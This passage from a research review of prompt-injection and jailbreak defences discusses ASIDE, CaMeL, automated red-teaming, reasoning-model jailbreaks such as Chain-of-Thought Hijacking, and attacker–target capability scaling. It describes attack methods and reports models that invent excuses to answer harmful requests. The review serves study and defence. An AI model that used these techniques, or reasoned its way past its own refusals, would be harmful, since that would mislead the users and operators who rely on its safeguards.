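Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, used a fixed rotation instead. Tokens in instructions keep their usual embeddings, while the software changes the embedding of each data token as follows:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

For example, (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). The two lists are at a right angle because multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives −3 + 3 − 10 + 10 = 0. The rotation adds no parameters to train and leaves the distances between data tokens unchanged. The researchers tried eight angles on one Qwen model, and 90° separated instructions from data best. Software applies the rotation based on where the text came from, so an attacker can't prevent it by changing what an email says.

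Zverev and colleagues measured separation by adding an unrelated instruction to either the instructions or the data. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction only when it appears in the instructions. They trained six open models on about 52,000 ordinary exercises that contained no attacks. Compared with the same models using only markers and an explanatory prompt, ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). Adding a learned list of numbers, as in the 2024 method, gave no consistent improvement.

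Attacks also became less successful, though unevenly. On the text tasks from BIPIA, the 2023 benchmark of planted instructions, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a set of attacks from StruQ, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The rate on that set fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for the newest Qwen model but barely fell for Llama 2 7B, which did slightly worse on a harder version of the same attacks.

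The researchers also checked that the rotation itself was responsible. They took a trained ASIDE model and gave the planted instructions ordinary embeddings while leaving the other data rotated. The model then followed the planted instructions almost twice as often.

This experiment helps clarify how much of the problem comes from the single token stream. David C describes training and highlighting as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. ASIDE builds that distinction into the network's first layer, where a simple classifier can tell the two apart perfectly. Adding the distinction helped, so its absence was evidently part of the weakness. But the models still follow some planted instructions, so a network can have the distinction and fail to act on it. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges and ordinary training,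 and combining the rotation with training against attacks might work considerably better.

### More attacks, weaker training

Developers of these defences usually tested them first on existing attacks. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences, although developers had originally reported success rates near zero for most of them.

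One response is to automate the search for attacks and train on the results, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, an attacker that learns by self-play. But many of the attacks found this way may rely on the same few ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test of this by researchers from KTH in Sweden and the universities of Waterloo and Zhejiang. They ran two automated attackers against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

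The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. An attacker that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, tends to reuse it in new words. Training on thousands of rewordings may fix that weakness but leave others. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) supports the claim that attackers repeat themselves. In three training runs, the average embedding distance between attacks with the same goal fell by 35% to 40% while the attacks kept succeeding.

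The evidence that repetition weakens the defence is weaker. A difference of eight tasks is small, and the two attackers differ in more than the number of attacks they found. The larger collection did worse in three of four set-ups, but if either collection were equally likely to do worse in each set-up, the larger one would do worse in at least three about 31% of the time. The result also doesn't mean that training on attacks is worse than doing nothing, since the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had worked on all of them before the training.

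They also built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their injections over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Variety seems to improve the training, but this method has the same limit as the others, because developers can only measure resistance to the attacks they try.

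### Fixing the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, doesn't depend on the model resisting injections. Their system from Google DeepMind limits what an injection can do after it has fooled a model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in that email to give a different address. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

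1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, starts to run the program. It fetches the email and records that the text comes from an untrusted source.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must return an email address. The planted instruction fools this model, which returns the attacker's address.
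4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule that the recipient must be someone the user trusts. The attacker's address fails the check, so the interpreter asks the user whether to go ahead.

The attacker can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before anyone opened the email. Like a parameterised query, CaMeL therefore keeps the untrusted text d from changing the task t that the user's request s sets:

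P(t | s, d) = P(t | s)

This holds for every possible email, including ones that no researcher has thought of, because d never reaches the model that chooses t.

But the equation alone wouldn't have protected the user. In 2023, Willison proposed a similar pair of models without the interpreter's records, and Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could change the address in that system without changing the plan. CaMeL prevents this by attaching permissions, called capabilities, to each piece of data, which record where the data came from and who may read it. Willison acknowledges that he isn't a neutral judge of CaMeL, since it builds on his idea, but the mechanism is simple enough to check without relying on his opinion.

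The design also lets a company use a more capable planner without exposing it to injections. The privileged model has to be good at planning and programming, but it never reads text from strangers. The quarantined model reads that text, and it can be small and weak because tasks like extracting an address are easy.

### What still gets through

CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the system takes and where data can go, but not whether the text it produces is true. If an employee asks for a summary of the caterer's email, a planted instruction can still make the quarantined model praise his desserts in the summary. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can change the content of the email but not its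 recipient.

Someone also has to write and update the rules. Rules that are too loose can let data leak, and if they are too strict, the interpreter requests permission so often that the user approves everything without reading it. These requests are a reliable safeguard only when the user is paying attention, and even experts have lapses. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message in 2025 while jet-lagged.

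Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the data, though a hostile user can still influence the choice |
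| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading outside text | Change the details of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text without tools | Corrupt the text or values that the second model returns |
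| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps that come before the removal |

These designs differ greatly in how much protection they give. If a file-organising assistant commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them, an injection could still get it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. With map-reduce, a separate model would look at each file and answer only a set question, such as whether it is a tax document, so a malicious file could affect only how that file is handled.

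### The price in finished tasks

The safer designs usually make an agent less useful. For example, an assistant that answers questions from a database can avoid injections by never showing the results to a language model. But then the model can't check the results and revise a query that missed something. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they rely on current language models, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

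Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest". *AutoDojo* (2026) measured a much larger loss with three small, cheap models on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking work. The attack columns show results for the more successful of two sets of attacks, one fixed and one generated by the benchmark.

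| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more than half of their completed tasks, while GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the three without a defence, kept about two-thirds. The privileged model has to write a working program without seeing the data, which is hard for a weak model, so the loss may well shrink as privileged models improve. Three models are too few to establish this, but it would explain why people who use different models disagree about how much the defence reduces task completion.

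Better planners won't help with tasks whose steps depend on text written by a stranger. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever the caterer's form requires, the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the form. The system could use the form to choose among actions the employee has approved in advance, but the guarantee no longer holds if the form can add new ones.

In the same tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence completed 70.2% of its tasks, and at most 1.8% of the attacks against it succeeded. By these measures, it was as secure as GPT-5.4-mini with CaMeL, and more useful. But Haiku's result covers only the attacks in the benchmark, and new ones could succeed more often. CaMeL's protection against unauthorised actions doesn't depend on which attacks anyone has tried. A low measured attack success rate may be enough for an assistant that can only draft replies,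 but one that can make payments needs limits that hold even when the model is fooled.

### When the attacker is the user

None of these methods guarantees that a general assistant will resist jailbreaks. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and protects the resulting plan from text written by anyone else. If a user gets the privileged model to write a phishing email, there is no untrusted text to quarantine, and the interpreter will run the program as the user intended. The IBM models' training made planted instructions far less effective, but attacks typed by users still succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

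Two of the six designs can restrain a hostile user, but only in narrow applications. Suppose a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. With context minimisation, the software turns the message into a database query and deletes the message before the model replies, so the customer's arguments can't affect the price it quotes. An action selector goes further by limiting the model to approved replies, so it can't write anything harmful. People use general assistants to write things that no developer approved in advance, so their providers still have to rely on safety training and filters to stop harmful answers.

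## 2025 to 2026: whether longer reasoning protects a model or exposes it

Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, gave developers a new way to do safety training. OpenAI argued that a model with time to think could recognise an attack and refuse. During 2025, other researchers reported that reasoning could also lead a model to comply when it would otherwise have refused, or weaken its refusals. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models and attacks tested.

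### Teaching a model its own rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why ordinary safety training fails. A model has to respond without time to consider a borderline request. It also has to infer the rules from many labelled examples, because nobody shows it the rules.

Deliberative alignment is a training method meant to solve both problems:

1. The developer trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
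2. A model answers test requests with the relevant safety rules in its system prompt, and cites them in its chain of thought. The developer keeps the answers and deletes the rules from the prompts.
3. Training on these examples teaches the model to recall the rules and reason about them unprompted.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning further, using scores from a second model that can read the rules.

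OpenAI's example is a request written in ROT13, the letter-shifting code that Wei and colleagues had flagged as a future risk. o1 decoded the request in its chain of thought, identified it as an attempt to trick the model, and refused. Once the request was in plain text, the model could apply the rules it had already learned, which is the best argument that reasoning could reduce mismatched generalisation.

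OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in both its reasoning and its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### The same model with more time

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, also from OpenAI, avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers varied only how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, and they didn't train either model against the attacks.

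In one group of tests, the model had to solve a math problem while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by seven. In another test, the model answered a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to print a particular word. More reasoning reduced the attacks' success rate, often to nearly zero.

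Attack success didn't always fall steadily as reasoning increased. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the right answer, attacks failed if the model did very little reasoning, apparently because it couldn't carry out the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often with slightly more reasoning, then less often as reasoning increased further. The weakest agents in AgentDojo may also have resisted attacks because they couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions.

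Longer reasoning had mixed results against harmful requests. Against 35 known jailbreaks, robustness rose almost continuously as the target model reasoned for longer. But when another language model could rewrite each harmful request up to 25 times, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity, because the rewriting often removed the harmful intent. For example, a request for help with hiding something became a general question about privacy. The target could answer that without breaking its rules, but the automatic judge still counted the attack as successful. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the test can't show whether reasoning helps against skilful rewording.

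The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five settings, about 16 at each of the three middle settings, and 22.6 at the highest. If every attempt at a given setting is equally likely to succeed, the chance of success per attempt fell from about 9% at the lowest setting to 4% at the highest. More reasoning did help, but an attacker could make up for it with about twice as many attempts.

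The researchers list four conditions for a model to follow safety rules under attack: it must separate the parts of its input, including instructions and data; rules must exist; the model must know them; and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. They say extra reasoning helps only with applying the rules. Deliberative alignment helps the model know the rules, but neither method creates a reliable boundary between instructions and data. In the mathematics tests, that boundary was unusually clear because the prompt marked the untrusted block and included an instruction to ignore it.

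### Reasoning without safety training

OpenAI had taught its models to reason about safety, but developers of open models often trained only for mathematics and code, or distilled a model by training it on a stronger model's answers. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with their ordinary counterparts. The two were DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 distilled from R1. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

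| Model | Reasoning model? | Harmful requests handled safely | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Prompt injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 52.9% | 82.1% | 25.1% |
| R1 distilled into Llama 3.3 | Yes | 46.0% | 74.6% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 38.8% | 84.6% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 51.6% | 73.9% | 40.2% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 70.1% | 56.6% | 15.5% |

Distillation made Llama worse at handling plain harmful requests, and the distilled model also did worse on three cybersecurity tests. In Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak tests, however, both DeepSeek reasoning models resisted better than their ordinary counterparts, which is an exception to their conclusion that distillation reduced safety in every test.

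Both reasoning models were more vulnerable to prompt injection overall, but the increase came from direct injections. Indirect injections worked about equally often on the two models in each pair. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that reasoning made these models more likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

o3-mini did better than both DeepSeek reasoning models on all three measures in the table. Since all three models reason, reasoning alone can't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the R1 models had too little safety training, though outsiders couldn't examine all the protections around o3-mini.

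### Arguing towards a harmful answer

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied how reasoning training affects models that already refuse harmful requests. They sent 313 such requests, with no jailbreak, to reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. After training on subjects such as mathematics and code, the reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from.

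The chains of thought show part of the reason. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model recognised the crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. The user had not said this. The model had invented the kind of excuse a user might include in a jailbreak. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

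Three of these models could still recognise the requests as harmful, labelling 95% to 99% of them unsafe when asked to classify them. Yong and Bach looked for the cause inside one 7-billion-parameter model. They identified one pattern of internal activity associated with complying and another with perceiving harm, then measured how each changed after a self-jailbreaking sentence. On average, the compliance score rose by 3.1 and the perceived-harm score fell by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, both scores barely changed. Artificially strengthening the perceived-harm pattern after the excuse made the model refuse more often.

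Fixing the problem in this model took little extra data. Its reasoning training used 1,000 examples from science and mathematics, and adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety raised its refusal rate above 95% without reducing its reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences, but the model had become less compliant and refused despite them.

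The failure occurred even with short reasoning, since Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning budget at 500 tokens. How the model had learned to use its reasoning mattered more than the reasoning's length.

Their results also challenge a mathematical argument for reasoning. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, consider the topics that a model is willing to write about in response to an attack. Let V be the share of those topics that people would judge dangerous:

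V = dangerous topics the model accepts / all topics it accepts

Each topic is weighted by how likely the attack is to elicit it. Lu and colleagues assume that each step of reasoning rules out some topics, and that the dangerous share of those topics is greater than V. Suppose a model accepts 100 equally likely topics, 20 of them dangerous. If reasoning rules out ten, including six dangerous ones, 14 of the remaining 90 are dangerous and V falls from 20% to about 16%. They add that reasoning can also make the remaining harmful answers more detailed. In this example, the benefit would disappear if each remaining dangerous topic became about 29% more harmful.

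The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but self-jailbreaking violates them. A model that invents innocent explanations starts to accept topics it had recognised as dangerous. If it accepts ten more topics, eight of them dangerous, V rises to about 25%. The argument therefore applies to models that use reasoning to check requests, but it can't establish that a given model does this.

### When the attacker can see the reasoning

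OpenAI's experiments judged only the final result, and the company normally hides the full chain of thought, but many open models show it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this visibility matters on 12 open reasoning models. They capped reasoning at a set number of tokens and told models that stopped early to continue.

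Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped or made little difference when they judged only the final answers. The model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and 75% with 16,000. It also became better at protecting a secret contained in its system prompt. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the prompts, which told the models to ignore instructions in the data, because more reasoning let the models recognise that this warning applied.

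The results reversed when the reasoning itself was judged. In a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, robustness against prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. For harmful requests, robustness fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues explain this by treating each token of reasoning as another chance to reveal something harmful. If that chance is at least 0.01% for every token, the chance of at least one harmful disclosure is at least about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. This total risk can't fall as the visible text grows, but it need not keep rising. Once its reasoning reaches a refusal, a model may be much less likely to write something harmful, so the chance per token could drop to almost nothing.

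Harmful material in a model's reasoning does damage in some attacks but not others. If an assistant considers a planted instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it, the user is not harmed. But a password is leaked as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, and a user can read dangerous instructions there even if the final answer is a refusal. On a test involving malicious code, Zhou and colleagues found that 49.6% of R1's answers were safe but only 38.9% of its reasoning was.

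Hiding the reasoning removes some of these risks, but attackers in a competition still got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that call tools while they reason can also do damage before they answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this and found that one model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The model wasn't built to use tools in this way, so the result is only a rough guide to real agents.

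Visible reasoning also shows attackers what to imitate if they want their text to pass as the model's own trusted chain of thought.

### Reasoning for too long

Even hidden reasoning can be a weakness if an attacker controls what the model thinks about. The OpenAI researchers had noticed that, at all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. They suspected that the models had become trapped in unproductive thinking. This pattern alone doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the failures, because difficult attacks might have caused both.

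*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes a model work through a long, harmless puzzle before it deals with a harmful request, and adjusts the prompt in response to the model's answers. On 100 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models reached only 22% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The o4-mini result is notable because OpenAI developed deliberative alignment for that model's series.

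The team included researchers from Oxford, Anthropic, Stanford and the company Martian. A language model wrote the attack prompts, but the study tested reasoning models as targets. Other researchers have studied how well such models attack. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Smarter, Not Safer* (2025) said that advanced reasoning makes models easier to jailbreak. The main experiments can't establish this because they didn't compare reasoning models with ordinary ones. They show that reasoning models had a serious weakness, but ordinary models could still be easier to exploit in other ways.

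The direct evidence about reasoning length is weaker than press reports suggested. Nolan (2025), in *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, reported that the attack success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% at normal length and 80% or more with extended reasoning. Those figures come from a preliminary test of one open model, s1-32B. Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in the same family of models, so longer reasoning may have given s1-32B more chances to generate justifications for complying. Zhao and colleagues' attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With 50 requests in each test, these differences show no clear trend.

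### How a refusal can fade

Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation inside an open model, Qwen3-14B. They subtracted its average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The result, v, is a direction associated with refusal. They then measured the strength of the refusal signal as

R = h · v

where h is the model's internal activity at the last token of the input. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding the results. Removing this direction from the model's activity raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to harmless requests cut compliance from 94% to 1%. The signal therefore has a real effect on refusal, at least in this model.

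Zhao and colleagues next varied the amount of puzzle reasoning before the answer from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew, the refusal signal in the later layers weakened for harmful requests but changed little for harmless ones. The model also gave less attention to the harmful request relative to the puzzle. They call this refusal dilution. A 50-token request makes up 5% of a 1,000-token text but only about 0.1% of a 47,000-token one. A model doesn't have to divide its attention evenly, but in these tests it didn't shift enough attention to the request to fully offset the added length.

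Nolan wrote that the model almost completely ignores the harmful instruction. That can't be quite right, because a model that ignored the instruction couldn't carry it out. The instruction must still influence the answer enough for the model to comply, but its influence on refusal has become too weak.

To test the cause, Zhao and colleagues disabled six attention heads, parts of the network that select which earlier text to use. They chose heads whose attention to the harmful request had declined as the reasoning got longer. Disabling them weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads did. This links the heads to refusal, but it doesn't show how much of the attack's success on commercial models comes from dilution, since the puzzle may also help by disguising the request.

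Other experiments show that a chain of thought can strengthen refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse refusals by altering the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. They succeeded 39% of the time when they kept the model's original reasoning and 70% when they removed it. When they let the model write new reasoning while they were altering its activity, they succeeded 94% of the time. About half of this effect remained when they kept the new reasoning but stopped altering the model.

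The text of the reasoning can preserve a decision to refuse or comply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether distilled models refused. This resembles the earlier finding that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, except that for these models the opening words that matter are in the chain of thought.

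These results are consistent with dilution. Longer reasoning can support a refusal, but only if the model uses it to consider whether to answer. Thousands of tokens of reasoning about a puzzle can weaken the refusal.

### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. They used 35 sets of attack prompts and sampled three responses for each prompt. Attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the others, but which group was more vulnerable depended on the type of attack.

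| Type of attack | Sets of prompts | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from an automated, branching search | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Text added to the end of a request | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play as an unrestricted AI | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Control codes for computer terminals | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
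| Requests for malicious web code | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

The overall difference of three points depends heavily on the mix of attack types. Almost half of the prompt sets are role-play attacks, while the two types with the largest increases contribute one set each. If each type counted equally, attacks would succeed 45.1% of the time against reasoning models and 44.4% against ordinary ones, so the reasoning models would be slightly more vulnerable.

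The largest increases also varied by model family. Jailbreaks from the automated search worked 3.7% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 81.5% against R1. In the Llama family, they worked 48.1% of the time against the ordinary model and 25.9% against the reasoning model. Results for the added text followed the same pattern. It never worked on the ordinary DeepSeek and Qwen models but worked more than 40% of the time on their reasoning versions, and it never worked on the Llama reasoning model.

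Krishna and colleagues suggest that ordinary models may ignore strange text at the end of a prompt, whereas some reasoning models try to interpret it. This would be another case of better comprehension making a model vulnerable. The Llama result shows that the weakness isn't inevitable, but the two Llama models differ in more than reasoning. Meta made the ordinary model, with 70 billion parameters, and the chip company NVIDIA made the reasoning version, with 49 billion. In the Qwen pair, the ordinary model is a specialist in code. Only the DeepSeek models have the same developer and size and don't differ in purpose in this way.

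*The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reported the less favourable result that jailbreaks broke models with a thinking mode more easily. The researchers reduced the harm by inserting safety instructions into the thinking, which again suggests that the content of the reasoning matters.

### Why the results disagree

Distillation and narrow reasoning training explain much of the evidence that longer reasoning makes models easier to exploit. Both can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the resulting failures can look like effects of reasoning. Yong and Bach's repair helps separate these causes because it removed most of the failures but kept the reasoning. Models with these problems were also easier to test because they were open, so researchers could see the chain of thought and alter the network. Closed models often had more safety training, hidden reasoning and other protections,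 so it is hard to isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing them with open models.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes an explanation for the remaining differences. It predicts that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, because a model that has learned to resist some attacks can use reasoning to apply what it learned to new combinations. In the experiments, extra computation added more robustness to models that were already robust, and differences in model size didn't explain the results. The explanation fits the gains in o1 and the small effect on harmful requests in many open models. It fits the puzzle attack less well, because that attack succeeded against models with considerable safety training. The explanation could still hold if computation spent on the puzzle doesn't count as time spent checking the request.

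More thinking can fail to help even when a model's only task is to detect attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested models as filters that classify prompts as harmful or harmless. Every model scored better with its thinking mode off, on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. The thinking budgets were small, at 1,024 tokens for Claude and Gemini and the low setting for GPT models, so longer reasoning might still help.

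Longer reasoning has helped more recent models in at least one kind of test. *CAVEAT* (2026) measured how often shopping agents made the best purchase in an environment designed to steer them towards a worse one. GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then levelled off at 48.3% at high effort. At low effort, GPT-5 and its smaller versions never made the best purchase.

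This supports the idea that reasoning gives an agent time to notice manipulation. But the agents had a clear goal, and the test didn't involve harmful requests or an attacker trying to waste their reasoning. The agents also still chose worse under pressure than when making the same choices without it, so part of their failure came from the steering rather than an inability to find the best purchase.

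## 2025 to 2026: what capability does for attackers, for targets and for the yield of an attack

Tests of reasoning models usually keep the attack fixed and change the target. Real attackers also improve, partly because they can use language models to write their prompts. Each new generation therefore gives attackers better tools as well as different targets. Several studies from this period measured these effects separately, and one also measured how much useful work an attacker gets from a model after a successful attack.

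### Six hundred pairs of attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They tested more than 600 pairs from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers were all open models, while the targets also included closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

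Models with safety training tend to refuse to attack other models, so the researchers undid that training in the attackers by training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples. The attackers' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, changed by at most four percentage points.

Each attacker used four published methods. In two of them, the attacker repeatedly rewrites its prompt in response to the target's replies. Another draws on a list of persuasion techniques, and the last leads up to the harmful request over several turns. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A judge that took no part in the attack marked every reply. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers recorded the success rate of the best method.

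More capable models were better attackers. Their average success rate rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores, with a rank correlation above 0.84. More capable targets were also harder to break. Their vulnerability fell slowly until their scores approached the strongest attacker's, about 0.62, and then quickly. In the early benchmarks, more capable targets tended to be easier to attack, but those benchmarks mostly tested prompt injection, while these attacks were jailbreaks.

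The result about attackers is more reliable than the result about targets. Safety training can explain why an attacker does better against one target than another, but not why one attacker does better than another when both use the same methods on the same target. Panfilov and colleagues would have preferred to measure safety training directly, but developers rarely disclose how much they do.

An attacker's success correlated most closely with its scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy, and less closely with those in science and engineering. The researchers suspect that good attackers rely on persuasion. All the correlations were high, since a capable model does well in nearly every subject, so the differences between them only hint at the cause.

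### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues then related success to the difference between the two models. They put the MMLU-Pro scores on a log-odds scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 0.80 means four right answers for every wrong one, so its logit is ln 4, or about 1.39. The capability gap is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

which is positive when the attacker is the more capable model. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the gap to the logit of the attack success rate. The median line across targets was

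logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

In ordinary percentages this line becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%.

The researchers used the formula to forecast how well people will do as attackers. They gave a human attacker an assumed score of 0.898, which has a logit of about 2.18. Against a target that scores 0.80, the gap is 2.18 − 1.39 = 0.79, so logit(ASR) is 1.73 × 0.79 − 0.79, or about 0.58. That corresponds to a success rate of 64%. Against a target that scores 0.95, the gap is about −0.77, logit(ASR) is about −2.12, and the success rate is 11%. The formula gives these predictions for three attackers:

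| Attacker's score | Target scoring 0.62 | Target scoring 0.80 | Target scoring 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 31% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 31% | 3% |
| 0.898 | 89% | 64% | 11% |

Each row shows a fixed attacker doing worse as targets improve, which is why Panfilov and colleagues expect human red-teaming to become less effective. A fixed target also becomes easier to break as attackers improve, as each column shows. If a company released a model scoring 0.80 when the best available attacker scored 0.62, the predicted success rate of attacks on that model would rise from 9% to 31% once an attacker also scored 0.80. The researchers therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

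If attackers always have models as capable as their targets, the gap stays at zero, and the predicted rate stays at 31% however capable both sides become. On this account, capability protects a target only while attackers lack access to equally capable models.

### Can the curve predict future targets?

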